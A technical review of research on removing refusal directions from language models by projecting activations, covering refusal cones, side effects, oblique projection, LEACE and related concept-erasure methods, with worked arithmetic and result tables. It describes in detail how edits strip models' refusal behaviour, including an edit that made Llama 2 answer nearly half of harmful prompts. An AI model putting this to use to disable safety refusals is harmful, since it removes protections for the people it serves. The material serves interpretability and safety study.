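Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for regions of directions that control refusal. A *concept cone* contains every direction you can build by combining a few perpendicular basis vectors with non-negative weights. With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Adding any direction in a refusal cone should cause refusals, and projecting it out should stop them, with little effect on harmless prompts.

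They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and projected each one out separately. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones.

A cone shows that more than one direction can control refusal, but it doesn't require several mechanisms, because a single read-out can produce a two-dimensional cone. Suppose the read-out is the sum of two coordinates, and the model refuses whenever that sum exceeds 8. A harmful prompt has the activation (6, 6), with a sum of 12. Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 6), and removing (0, 1) leaves (6, 0), so either removal reduces the sum to 6 and stops the refusal. Removing (0.6, 0.8), from the middle of the cone, leaves (0.96,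 −0.72), with a sum of 0.24, which also stops it. Removing (0.6, −0.8), which is outside the cone, leaves a sum of 11.76, and the model still refuses.

With five equal coordinates instead of two, removing one basis vector would lower the sum by only 20%. The single read-out would then produce a five-dimensional cone only if a loss that small were enough to stop refusal. If this picture is right, the basis vectors, which lie at the edges of the cone, should also work worst, and larger cones should be less reliable. Wollschläger and colleagues report both patterns, though there could be other explanations.

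### What several directions show about redundancy

The researchers' main evidence for separate mechanisms comes from removing several representationally independent directions together. In Gemma-2-2B, each additional direction suppressed more refusals. Removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-of-means direction, though the gains diminished after four. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. The researchers conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

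The effects would also accumulate if the model had only one mechanism for deciding to refuse, with all the directions feeding into one read-out. Suppose the model refuses when the read-out exceeds 10, and each of three perpendicular directions contributes 4 to it. Three harmful prompts start with read-outs of 12, 16 and 20. Removing one direction stops the model from refusing the first prompt, removing two stops it from refusing the second as well, and removing all three stops it from refusing any of them.

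The results show that refusal is partly redundant, because several directions support it and the others can still sustain it on some prompts after one is removed. They don't show that the model contains several complete copies of a refusal mechanism. If it did, removing copies would have no effect until the last one was gone.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found a related redundancy in the information a linear classifier can extract from activations. After an edit removed the direction the classifier used, a newly trained classifier recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The information had remained in directions at right angles to the removed one.

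Removing more directions doesn't always have a larger effect. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) removed growing sets of principal directions, which are perpendicular by construction, from a limited band of layers. The table gives the share of prompts that the models still refused. Llama refused 97% of prompts before any edit.

| Directions removed | Llama | Llama, random directions | Qwen |
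|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 93% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% | 1% |
| 50 | 3% | 95% | 1% |

In Qwen, refusals fell steadily, but in Llama they rose from 80% to 92% when the number of removed directions went from three to five. With 100 responses per condition, the 95% confidence intervals just overlap (71–87% and 85–96%), so the rebound is probably real but not certain. The study suggests redundancy as the reason but acknowledges that its data don't exclude others. One possibility is that a removed direction had been suppressing refusal, as in the neuron that wrote more of u after v was removed.

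### Steering after subtracting the overlap

If a side effect came only from overlap, subtracting the overlap beforehand should prevent it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Behavioral Couplings* with pairs of behaviours they had linked through training.

The researchers invented three characters with two behaviours each and trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about each character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training alone, the models almost never showed either of a character's behaviours. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on one behaviour, the other appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning didn't produce the second behaviour.

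For the steering experiment they used only Qwen3.5-9B. They computed a direction for each behaviour as a difference of means, then added the first behaviour's direction to the activations at one layer. In a second version, they first subtracted from that direction its projection onto the second behaviour's direction, leaving the two at right angles. The table gives the highest rate at which the second behaviour appeared.

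| Steered towards | Second behaviour | Full direction | Overlap subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics and computing | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

Steering also produced the intended behaviour in up to 100% of responses in every case, with or without the subtraction.

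These figures are rough. Each setting had only ten responses, so the change from 60% to 70% is a single response. Each figure is also the highest rate across 32 layers and several strengths, which inflates it. This inflation can't explain the whole result, because steering the model that hadn't seen the documents gave a rate of 0% at every layer and strength tested.

Overlap between the two measured directions therefore can't fully explain the second behaviour. The corrected vector left the component along the second direction unchanged at the layer where the researchers added it, so later layers may have computed the second behaviour from the first. Training had taught the model to associate both behaviours with the same character. The second behaviour may also have directions that the researchers didn't measure, and the corrected vector could still overlap with those.

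The experiment adds a direction instead of projecting one out, and it uses links that the researchers created on purpose, so it doesn't show whether removing the direction for owls would also remove the preference for acacias. Even the fine-tuned links didn't always work both ways, since training on discouraging friendships never made the model talk like a rubber duck.

### When zero is not the neutral value

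A projection can have side effects even if no second behaviour direction is involved, because it sets the component along the removed direction to 0, which may be far from any value that the later layers normally receive.

Suppose the component b along a direction v averages −40 on prompts that a model answers and −35 on prompts that it refuses. The averages differ by 5, but projecting out v sets b to 0, which shifts them by 40 and 35. A neuron that computes max(0, b + 30) outputs 0 at both averages before the edit and 30 after it. If its layer writes that output along a direction u perpendicular to v, the component along u rises by 30 on an ordinary harmless prompt. Setting b to −40 on every prompt would also remove the average difference between the groups, but the neuron would still output 0.

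Marshall and colleagues proposed this correction under the name affine concept editing. They examined the activations of the recurrent model that produced gibberish and found that plain projection was a much stronger intervention there than in Llama 2. So the size of the side effect depends on how far a model's usual activations lie from zero along v, which can differ between models even if v plays the same role in both.

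The reference level also depends on the purpose of the edit. Marshall and colleagues use the average when the behaviour is absent, because they want to switch the behaviour off. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), a study of vision networks, uses the overall average instead. It removes each response's deviation from that average, which erases differences between images without changing the average response. In the example with equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, this would set every component to −37.5. That suits a test of whether a network needs the information, but it might not stop refusals, because −37.5 is still above the usual level on answered prompts.

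In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Marshall and colleagues controlled refusal most consistently by moving the component somewhat beyond the two averages rather than resetting it to either one. They used −0.5 and 1.5 on a scale where 0 is the average without refusal and 1 is the average with it. They suggest that the direction may be imperfect or that the edit doesn't fully erase the information.

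### Rescaling enlarges what is left

If an edit shortens the activation, the usual rescaling before the next layer enlarges everything that remains, including components at right angles to the removed direction.

The activation 2u + v has squared length 5, of which v contributes 1, or 20%. Rescaled to length 1, the activation has a component of 2/√5 = 0.894 along u. If we project out v before rescaling, this component is 1. Removing v therefore increases the rescaled component along u by a factor of 1/√0.8 = 1.118, or about 12%.

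Every remaining component grows by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. But neurons' thresholds stay fixed, so a neuron that activates only at a reading of 0.95 or more along u is inactive before the edit and active after it. Rescaling also makes the final predictions more confident. Suppose one word's score is 2 higher than another's before the model converts scores into probabilities. If v affects neither score, the gap grows to 2.24 and the odds rise from 7.4:1 to about 9.4:1.

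Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. When they replaced one head's output, the rest of the model often made up for part of the loss, and they attribute possibly 30% of that compensation to rescaling alone. If rescaling enlarges the final activation by a factor k, the score of the correct next word changes by

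(k − 1) × old score + k × change in the head's own contribution

If the score was 10 before removal and the head contributed 0.5 of it, then with k = 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. With k = 1.06, the score rises by 0.07, so removing a helpful head appears to improve the model. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they set a head's output to zero.

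Replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero doesn't stop rescaling from enlarging the rest of the stream. For one head in a small model, on the words where that head mattered most, rescaling enlarged the rest in 100% of cases after zeroing and in 98.75% after substituting the average. These percentages may not carry over to behaviour directions, but the same arithmetic applies to any edit that shortens the stream.

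The usual control experiment, projecting out a random direction, can miss this effect. In a stream of 3,584 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/3,584 of an activation's squared length, so removing it enlarges the rest by about 0.01%. A behaviour direction may account for far more. To rule out rescaling as the cause of a side effect, the control would have to shorten the activation by as much as removing the behaviour direction does.

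### How far benchmark losses are evidence of overlap

A lower benchmark score shows that an edit wasn't fully selective, but it doesn't identify a second direction. The same drop could come from overlap between directions, indirect effects in later layers, rescaling, or setting a component to zero when zero is an abnormal value for it.

Removing a refusal direction most clearly lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the scores after projecting out the difference-of-means direction with the scores after projecting out a direction chosen to preserve the model's outputs on harmless prompts.

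| Model | Unedited | Difference of means removed | Sparing direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

In Gemma 2 9B, removing either direction suppressed refusals about equally well, but removing one lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.3 points and removing the other lowered it by 4.4. So nearly half of the larger loss wasn't necessary for removing refusal. The remaining 4.4 points may reflect something that refusal and truthfulness share. For example, declining to endorse a conspiracy theory might use the same mechanism as declining a harmful request. Or a better choice of direction might reduce the loss further.

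The benchmark results give some support to overlap. Removing the difference-of-means direction never changed a score by more than 2.6 points on three other tests, which covered science questions, school mathematics and general knowledge, and some scores rose. General damage should have lowered these scores too. However, the TruthfulQA score used here measures how much probability a model gives to true answers, so it can change with small shifts in probability that would leave a right-or-wrong score unchanged. Rescaling alone can cause such shifts.

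Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, lose more general ability. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four of them, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Removing a refusal direction lowered the score in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, typically by 5–30% of the original score. The researchers suggest that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general abilities.

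The comparison includes only the original and edited models, so it can't show whether the loss comes from entanglement or general disturbance. Some of the edited models' reasoning broke down. On harmful prompts, removing one refusal direction raised the share of generations that GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish from 2.4% to 39.9%, partly because the model got stuck in loops or produced gibberish. Removing the other direction, which was used for the benchmarks, raised the share only to 4.1%. Unfinished answers therefore probably don't explain most of the loss, unless they are much more common on hard problems.

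Long reasoning can also magnify a small disturbance. If a solution needs 50 correct steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves about 60% of the problems. If the edit lowers the accuracy of each step to 98.5%, it solves about 47%, a relative loss of 22%. A loss in the range reported for reasoning models could come from a drop of half a percentage point in accuracy per step. Rescaling or an abnormal zero might cause that drop even if refusal and reasoning don't overlap.

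## Can overlapping directions be separated before the edit?

A researcher who knows which behaviour is at risk can change the edit to protect it. In the two-number stream, let v = (0.6, 0.8) be the refusal direction to remove and u = (1, 0) the warning direction to protect. Their cosine similarity is ρ = 0.6.

Plain projection removes v completely but shortens u to 0.8.

A trimmed projection removes only the part of v that is orthogonal to u. It first subtracts v's component along u, which gives v − ρu = (0, 0.8), and then projects out the direction of that remainder, (0, 1). Since u has no component along (0, 1), it doesn't change. But v becomes (0.6, 0), so it keeps 60% of its length, all along u.

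An oblique projection removes v and keeps u:

x' = x − v(w·x), where w = (v − ρu)/(1 − ρ²)

Plain projection subtracts along v and also uses v to measure how much to subtract. The oblique version still subtracts along v but measures the amount with w. In the example, w = (0, 0.8)/0.64 = (0, 1.25). The inner product of w with u is 0, so the edit leaves u unchanged, and its inner product with v is 1, so the edit removes all of v. Applying the oblique edit twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the proof that activation edits and weight edits are equivalent also holds for the oblique edit.

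| Edit | u becomes | v becomes | Refused average (5, 5) becomes | Answered average (2, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | (0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Trimmed projection | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (5, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Oblique projection | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.25, 0) | (1.25, 0) |

The trimmed projection leaves the two averages 3 units apart, compared with 5 before the edit. If refusal depends on the part that v shares with u, the model may keep refusing. The oblique projection moves both averages to the same point, because each contains 1.25 units of u and they differ only in how much v they contain.

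Keeping u doesn't guarantee that the model will keep adding warnings. On refused prompts, the reading along u still falls from 5 to 1.25, because 3.75 of it came from v. A later layer that adds a warning whenever this reading exceeds 3 will no longer add one for these prompts.

One could instead ask the edit to preserve readings. In a study of image classifiers, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define ideal erasure as setting one concept's strength to zero while leaving the strength of every other concept unchanged. They add that real procedures may not achieve this. If we measure strength by the inner product, swapping v and w in the formula achieves it for one protected direction:

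x' = x − w(v·x)

This takes (5, 5) to (5, −3.75) and (2, 1) to (2, −1.5). The readings along v are now 0, but the averages along u are still 5 and 2, so a later layer can use that difference to refuse. A researcher removing v has to choose between protecting what earlier layers wrote along u and protecting what later layers read there, because each unit of v adds 0.6 to the reading along u.

### The price of exact separation

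The oblique projection can lengthen an activation. The vector (0.8, −0.6) has length 1 and is perpendicular to v, so plain projection wouldn't change it. Its inner product with w is −0.75, so the oblique projection adds 0.75v and produces (1.25, 0), which has length 1.25.

Samanta and colleagues prove that every linear edit that removes v and keeps u has this problem. Call the edit P, so that Pv = 0 and Pu = u. Split u into a part along v and a part along a unit vector s at right angles to v:

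u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

Applying P to both sides turns the left into u and deletes the v term on the right, which leaves

u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps, so Ps = u/√(1 − ρ²)

The vector s has length 1, and Ps has length 1/√(1 − ρ²), so any such edit lengthens at least one vector by that factor. The oblique projection never lengthens a vector by more than this, and it leaves vectors at right angles to both u and v unchanged.

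| Cosine ρ | Minimum worst-case amplification |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.92 | 2.55 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |
| 1 | no such edit exists |

In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for refusing hate speech and refusing to help with crimes have a cosine similarity of 0.92. Separating them exactly would amplify an activation by a factor of at least 2.55 if it lay entirely along the direction that grows most. Real activations contain many other components, so most would grow much less.

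Accepting an imperfect result lowers the price. Suppose an edit moves u by a distance of at most δ, leaves at most a length ε of v, and never lengthens anything by more than a factor K. Samanta and colleagues show that

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.92, an edit that removes v completely and amplifies nothing (ε = 0, K = 1) must move u by at least 0.61. If we allow the edit to double some activations (K = 2), the minimum falls to 0.22.

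Small errors in the measured directions also matter more when ρ, the cosine between u and v, is high. Suppose the measured u is (1, 0), but the true direction is tilted towards v, with a cosine of 0.995 to the measured one. After the oblique projection, the true direction keeps 92% of its length at ρ = 0.6 but only 29% at ρ = 0.99, so the protection largely fails at the higher value. A tilt towards v is the worst case. An error at right angles to both u and v has no effect, and most of the error will probably be of that kind in a stream with thousands of dimensions.

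### What INLP and LEACE guarantee

Before researchers applied projection to refusal, they used it to hide properties such as gender from classifiers. A direction for gender was easy to find, but removing it often left others from which a classifier could still predict gender. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove these as well.

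INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then projects out the direction the classifier uses, so the classifier gives every input the same score. It repeats this with a new classifier trained on the projected data until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so later rounds don't undo earlier ones. For a property with two values, each round removes at most one dimension.

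Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender associations from word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is about chance. A small neural network trained on the edited embeddings still reached 85.0%. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender could still be predictable among nurses alone, for instance, even if it isn't across all professions together.

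*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for successful linear erasure. A property is *linearly guarded* if no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant answer, for any convex loss (a penalty whose graph curves upwards, such as cross-entropy). This holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property.

With a convex loss, the average loss on a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction on a group equals its prediction for the group's average activation. If all groups share the same average activation, the predictor can't achieve a lower loss than the best constant prediction. If the averages differ, a classifier can reduce its cross-entropy loss by using the difference.

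Plain projection of the full difference of means meets this condition because it moves both averages to the same point. This holds only at the layer where the researcher measured the difference, and only on average over the prompts used to measure it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection of this kind hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

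Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance. It subtracts the overall average, whitens the data and finds the part that varies with the property. It then reverses the whitening and subtracts that part from the original activation. For a property with two values, this removes at most one direction in the whitened space, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. If the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible, the edit simplifies to

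x' = x − c(w·(x − m)), where w = Σ⁻¹c/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Here m is the overall average and c is the covariance between the activations and the property, which points along the difference of means. Apart from the added average, this is an oblique projection with c in place of v. But w depends on how the activations vary, and the formula contains no protected direction u. So although LEACE keeps the total change small, most of that change may still fall on a behaviour the researcher wanted to keep.

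*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that linear scores can still rank groups with equal averages. Suppose a score is 0 for every answered prompt and −1, −1 and 2 for three refused prompts. Both groups average 0, but a refused prompt scores below an answered one two times out of three.

Samanta and colleagues compared LEACE with other interventions on 30 copies of their small network in which features A and B pointed in opposite directions. The table gives the average results when the target was B. The detection score is the chance that an input containing B gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

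| Intervention | Detection of B | Error on A | Error on all outputs except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's output to stay near zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

LEACE damaged A almost as badly as plain projection did. No linear edit of the internal numbers could have removed B and kept A, because ρ = −1 here. So the experiment doesn't test the oblique projection at a cosine where it would work.

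Training only B's output left A completely unchanged, because A's output doesn't depend on B's output weights. But the network still contained information about B. Restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, raised detection from 0.504 to 0.820. Every behaviour in a language model uses the same word probabilities, so refusal has no separate output and this kind of repair doesn't transfer directly.

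### When two concepts are correlated

Even perpendicular directions can be hard to separate if their concepts occur together in the data. Suppose a stream has one coordinate that is 1 if the answer needs a warning and 0 if it doesn't, and another that is 1 on refused prompts and 0 on answered ones. The two directions have a cosine of 0. Half of the prompts are refused, and the first coordinate is 1 for 80% of the refused prompts and 20% of the answered ones.

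INLP's first classifier can use the refusal coordinate, which predicts refusal perfectly, and INLP then projects that coordinate out. The warning coordinate still predicts refusal with 80% accuracy, so INLP runs another round and removes it too, which deletes all information about warnings.

LEACE changes this stream less. It subtracts (0.6, 1) × (q − 0.5), where q is the refusal coordinate:

| Prompt | Before | After LEACE |
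|---|---|---|
| Refused, warning | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| Refused, no warning | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Answered, warning | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) |
| Answered, no warning | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) |

Both groups now average 0.5 on each coordinate. A threshold of 0.5 on the warning coordinate still separates prompts that need a warning from those that don't. But the later layers keep the threshold they learned in training. If that threshold is 0.8, the model will stop adding warnings to refused prompts and continue adding them to answered ones.

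The warning coordinate averaged 0.8 on refused prompts and 0.2 on answered ones, so it is a linear predictor of refusal. Any method that achieves linear guardedness must therefore change it. If the prompts were balanced so that warnings were equally common in both groups, INLP could stop after one round and LEACE would change only the refusal coordinate.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example. In a toy language with only two verb forms, "walk" is always plural and occurs 30% of the time, while "goes" is always singular and occurs 70% of the time. One coordinate of the representation encodes the verb and another encodes its number, singular or plural. After the number coordinate is set to zero, the verb coordinate still contains all 0.88 bits of information about number, even though the edit looks like perfect erasure. The only projection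 that removes this information sets both coordinates to zero, and then the model can't distinguish "walk" from "go".

Guerner and colleagues conclude that the criterion is wrong because it penalises an edit for a correlation in the language. They instead compute the information under an artificial distribution that pairs each verb with each number independently, including combinations that never occur in the toy language. Under that distribution, the verb carries no information about number, so deleting only the number coordinate counts as complete erasure.

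In real language models, LEACE found a single direction that contained much of the information about whether an English verb was singular or plural. Removing it left other information relatively intact, and changing the component along such a direction controlled which form of the verb the models generated. The same kind of control failed for grammatical gender in French, so separation that works for one concept may not work for another.

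SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, erases one concept while protecting a chosen second one. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), the edited activations must have no covariance with the concept to be erased, and their covariance with the concept to be kept must not change. These are the same two conditions as for the oblique projection, with covariance vectors in place of behaviour directions, so the amplification bound also applies to SPLINCE.

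In the warning example, the covariance vectors for refusal and warnings are (0.15, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.15). Their cosine similarity is 0.88 even though the coordinates are perpendicular, so SPLINCE amplifies some activations by a factor of at least 2.1. The researcher also needs labels for the second concept, and SPLINCE does not protect any behaviour without labels.

### What the applied methods leave behind

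Most practical attempts use a version of the trimmed projection, which protects the chosen behaviour but leaves the shared part of the target direction in place. How much this matters depends on whether the shared part alone can still produce the target behaviour.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, wanted chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, while still refusing harmful ones. They computed one direction from false refusals (of harmless requests) and another from true refusals (of harmful ones), using ordinary harmless prompts as the baseline for both. They then removed the false-refusal direction from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with and without first subtracting the part of it that lay along the true-refusal direction. The table shows the share of prompts the model answered.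 The OR-Bench-Hard and selected XSTest prompts are harmless but sound dangerous.

| Direction removed | Harmful prompts | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| False refusal, as measured | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False refusal, overlap subtracted | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

With the measured direction removed, the model answered nearly half of the harmful prompts, which the researchers wanted it to keep refusing. Subtracting the overlap prevented almost all of this damage but also weakened the edit, and the model still refused about a third of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Those refusals may depend on the overlap, which the edit left in place.

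The XSTest result is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 42.4% for what appears to be the same test. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them may be a refusal rate entered by mistake.

The gains were smaller in the other four models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, went from answering 4.7% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts to answering 30.5%. Across all five models, the share of harmful prompts answered never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by about one point at most.

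Wang and colleagues also made the protection adjustable by subtracting only a fraction of the overlap. Slightly less protection can allow the edit to remove much more of the target. In the two-number example, subtracting half the overlap gives the direction (0.3, 0.8) before scaling. Projecting this out removes 12% of u's squared length and leaves 0.28 of v, whereas full subtraction removes none of u and leaves 0.6 of v.

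Later experiments by Wollschläger's and Hahm's teams showed that making two directions orthogonal at one layer offers limited protection against side effects. Wang and colleagues' edit succeeded on the prompts and models they tested, but orthogonality therefore did not guarantee that success.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, protect many directions at once. They want an image classifier to forget one class, such as cats, and keep the rest. For each layer, they compute the average activation for every class and find the mixture of the retained classes' averages that comes closest to the average for cats. They remove the direction of the difference between the two, which is at right angles to every retained average. To do this, they edit the weights applied to the activation, making smaller changes in early layers,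 where classes share more features.

The edited weights give the same output as before for each retained class's average. At full strength, their output for the average cat is the one the original weights would give for the closest mixture of other animals and objects. In the shared-plus-specific model with c = 0.6 and nine retained classes, the forgotten class keeps 93% of its component along the shared direction.

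This leftover may be acceptable, because a network that has never seen a cat would still learn to detect fur from pictures of dogs. Hatami and colleagues compare the edited network with one retrained without the forgotten class. On four image datasets, they report that their edited networks resembled the retrained ones more closely than networks edited with some earlier methods did. Several of those methods mainly lowered the final score for the forgotten class and left it recognisable inside the network.

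The most detailed measurements of this trade-off come from image generation. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, edit the vectors through which a text prompt influences the image in Stable Diffusion. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes the component along the vector for the unwanted concept. Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, starts with a small set of concepts to keep, called anchors, and replaces the target vector t with

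d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The rows of B are the vectors of the M anchors. Multiplying by the inverse matrix shrinks the parts of t that lie along directions common among the anchors, and γ sets how strongly it does so. With t = (0.6, 0.8) and a single anchor (1, 0), projecting out d at full strength gives these results:

| γ | Squared length the anchor loses | Length of the target left |
|---|---|---|
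| Very large | 36% | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.50 |
| Near 0 | 0% | 0.60 |

A very large γ gives plain projection, and a γ near 0 gives the trimmed projection. Upman and colleagues tested several values of γ by erasing the actor Bruce Lee. They measured how well the images for Bruce Lee prompts still matched his name (the CLIP score) and how much the images of Tom Cruise changed (the FID). Lower is better for both. In their main experiment, the CLIP score was 30.77 before any edit.

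| Setting | Match to Bruce Lee | Change in Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVD | 18.95 | 11.72 |
| γ = 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 |
| γ = 0.50 | 17.27 | 7.56 |
| γ = 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 |
| γ = 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 |
| γ = 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 |

Lowering γ to 0.20 increased the protection and reduced the damage to Tom Cruise without weakening the erasure of Bruce Lee. The shared part, which may represent little more than a human face, apparently wasn't enough to produce a recognisable image of him. At γ = 0.10, the erasure collapsed, and the images matched Bruce Lee's name almost as well as they did without the edit. The formula changes d gradually, so the sudden collapse probably comes from how the image generator responds to what is left.

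Using anchors closely related to Bruce Lee made the edit protect part of what it was supposed to remove, so the match to his name rose from 17.19 to 22.88. Images of Tom Cruise also changed more, with the FID rising from 6.53 to 9.98. When the method erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, it removed Mickey less completely than AdaVD did. His score was 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD and 26.57 without any edit.

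Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, also edit image generators, but their edit leaves every retained direction exactly unchanged. They first subtract from the unwanted directions any part that lies in the span of the retained ones. They then search for inputs that bring the unwanted concept back, and remove the direction of each such input if a large enough part of it lies outside the retained span. An input that works entirely through that span will therefore still bring the concept back, however long the search continues.

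## How can one tell whether an edit has isolated a mechanism?

An edit can stop a model from refusing and still damage other behaviours, so the refusal rate alone can't show whether the edit is selective. A better test is to measure how much each edit changes each of several behaviours, and to record the results in a table with a row for each edit and a column for each behaviour. If an edit has isolated the mechanism of one behaviour, its row should show a large change in that behaviour and almost none in the others.

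### Why one row is not enough

Suppose that removing a direction stops refusals but doesn't affect warnings. Both behaviours may still depend on the same quantity, p. For example, suppose the model refuses when p exceeds 8 and adds a warning when p exceeds 4, and p is 10 on a typical harmful prompt. An edit that lowers p to 6 stops the refusal but keeps the warning, even though it weakens a mechanism both behaviours share.

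A second edit that stops warnings without changing refusals would rule out this explanation, because any value of p too low for a warning is also too low for a refusal. Psychologists call the combined pattern, in which each edit changes a different behaviour and leaves the other unchanged, a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example from brain injury, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech.

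*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* states that, in general, a single process p can't produce a double dissociation between two scores, C and D, if both depend only on p and neither ever falls when p rises. In a double dissociation, C is higher under condition 2 than under condition 1, while D is lower. The higher C means that p must be higher under condition 2, and the lower D means that p must be lower, which can't both be true.

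Two behaviours may share most of their machinery even when separate edits can remove each without affecting the other. Similarly, if a house has two doorbell buttons connected to the same bell, cutting the wire from either button disables only that button.

Two behaviours can also use the same parts to different degrees. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged a small neural network that had learned to read words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it, while abstract words relied more on the feed-forward connections. Damaging the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words, and damaging the feed-forward ones mainly impaired abstract words, although the network had no separate module for either. Chater concludes that double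 dissociation alone can't reliably reveal the structure of a mind, and that each case needs other evidence.

### Random edits, stronger edits and new behaviours

Any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect as the edit. To rule this out, researchers compare the edit with random edits that change the activations by the same amount. Removing a single random direction usually isn't a fair comparison, because it changes the activations by a different amount.

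Comparing an edit with a single random edit isn't enough either. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with only one mechanism in which some cases looked like double dissociations but were just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random edits change the gap between two scores by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among 200 such edits, the most extreme will typically change the gap by about 14 points in each direction. A researcher who picks the best of 200 candidate directions should therefore compare it with the best of 200 random ones.

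Varying the strength of an edit tests whether a behaviour survived only because its read-out started far enough above the threshold. Suppose refusals and warnings each have a read-out of 15, and each occurs only if its read-out is above 10. Edit A subtracts 6 from the refusal read-out and 4 from the warning read-out. Edit B subtracts 4 from the refusal read-out and 6 from the warning read-out.

| Edit | Refusal read-out | Warning read-out | Behaviour lost |
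|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | None |
| A | 9 | 11 | Refusal |
| B | 11 | 9 | Warning |
| A, 1.5 times as strong | 6 | 9 | Both |

The first three rows show a perfect double dissociation, yet each edit weakens the other behaviour two thirds as much as it weakens its target. The stronger edit reveals this, and so would measuring the behaviours with a graded score instead of counting refusals and warnings.

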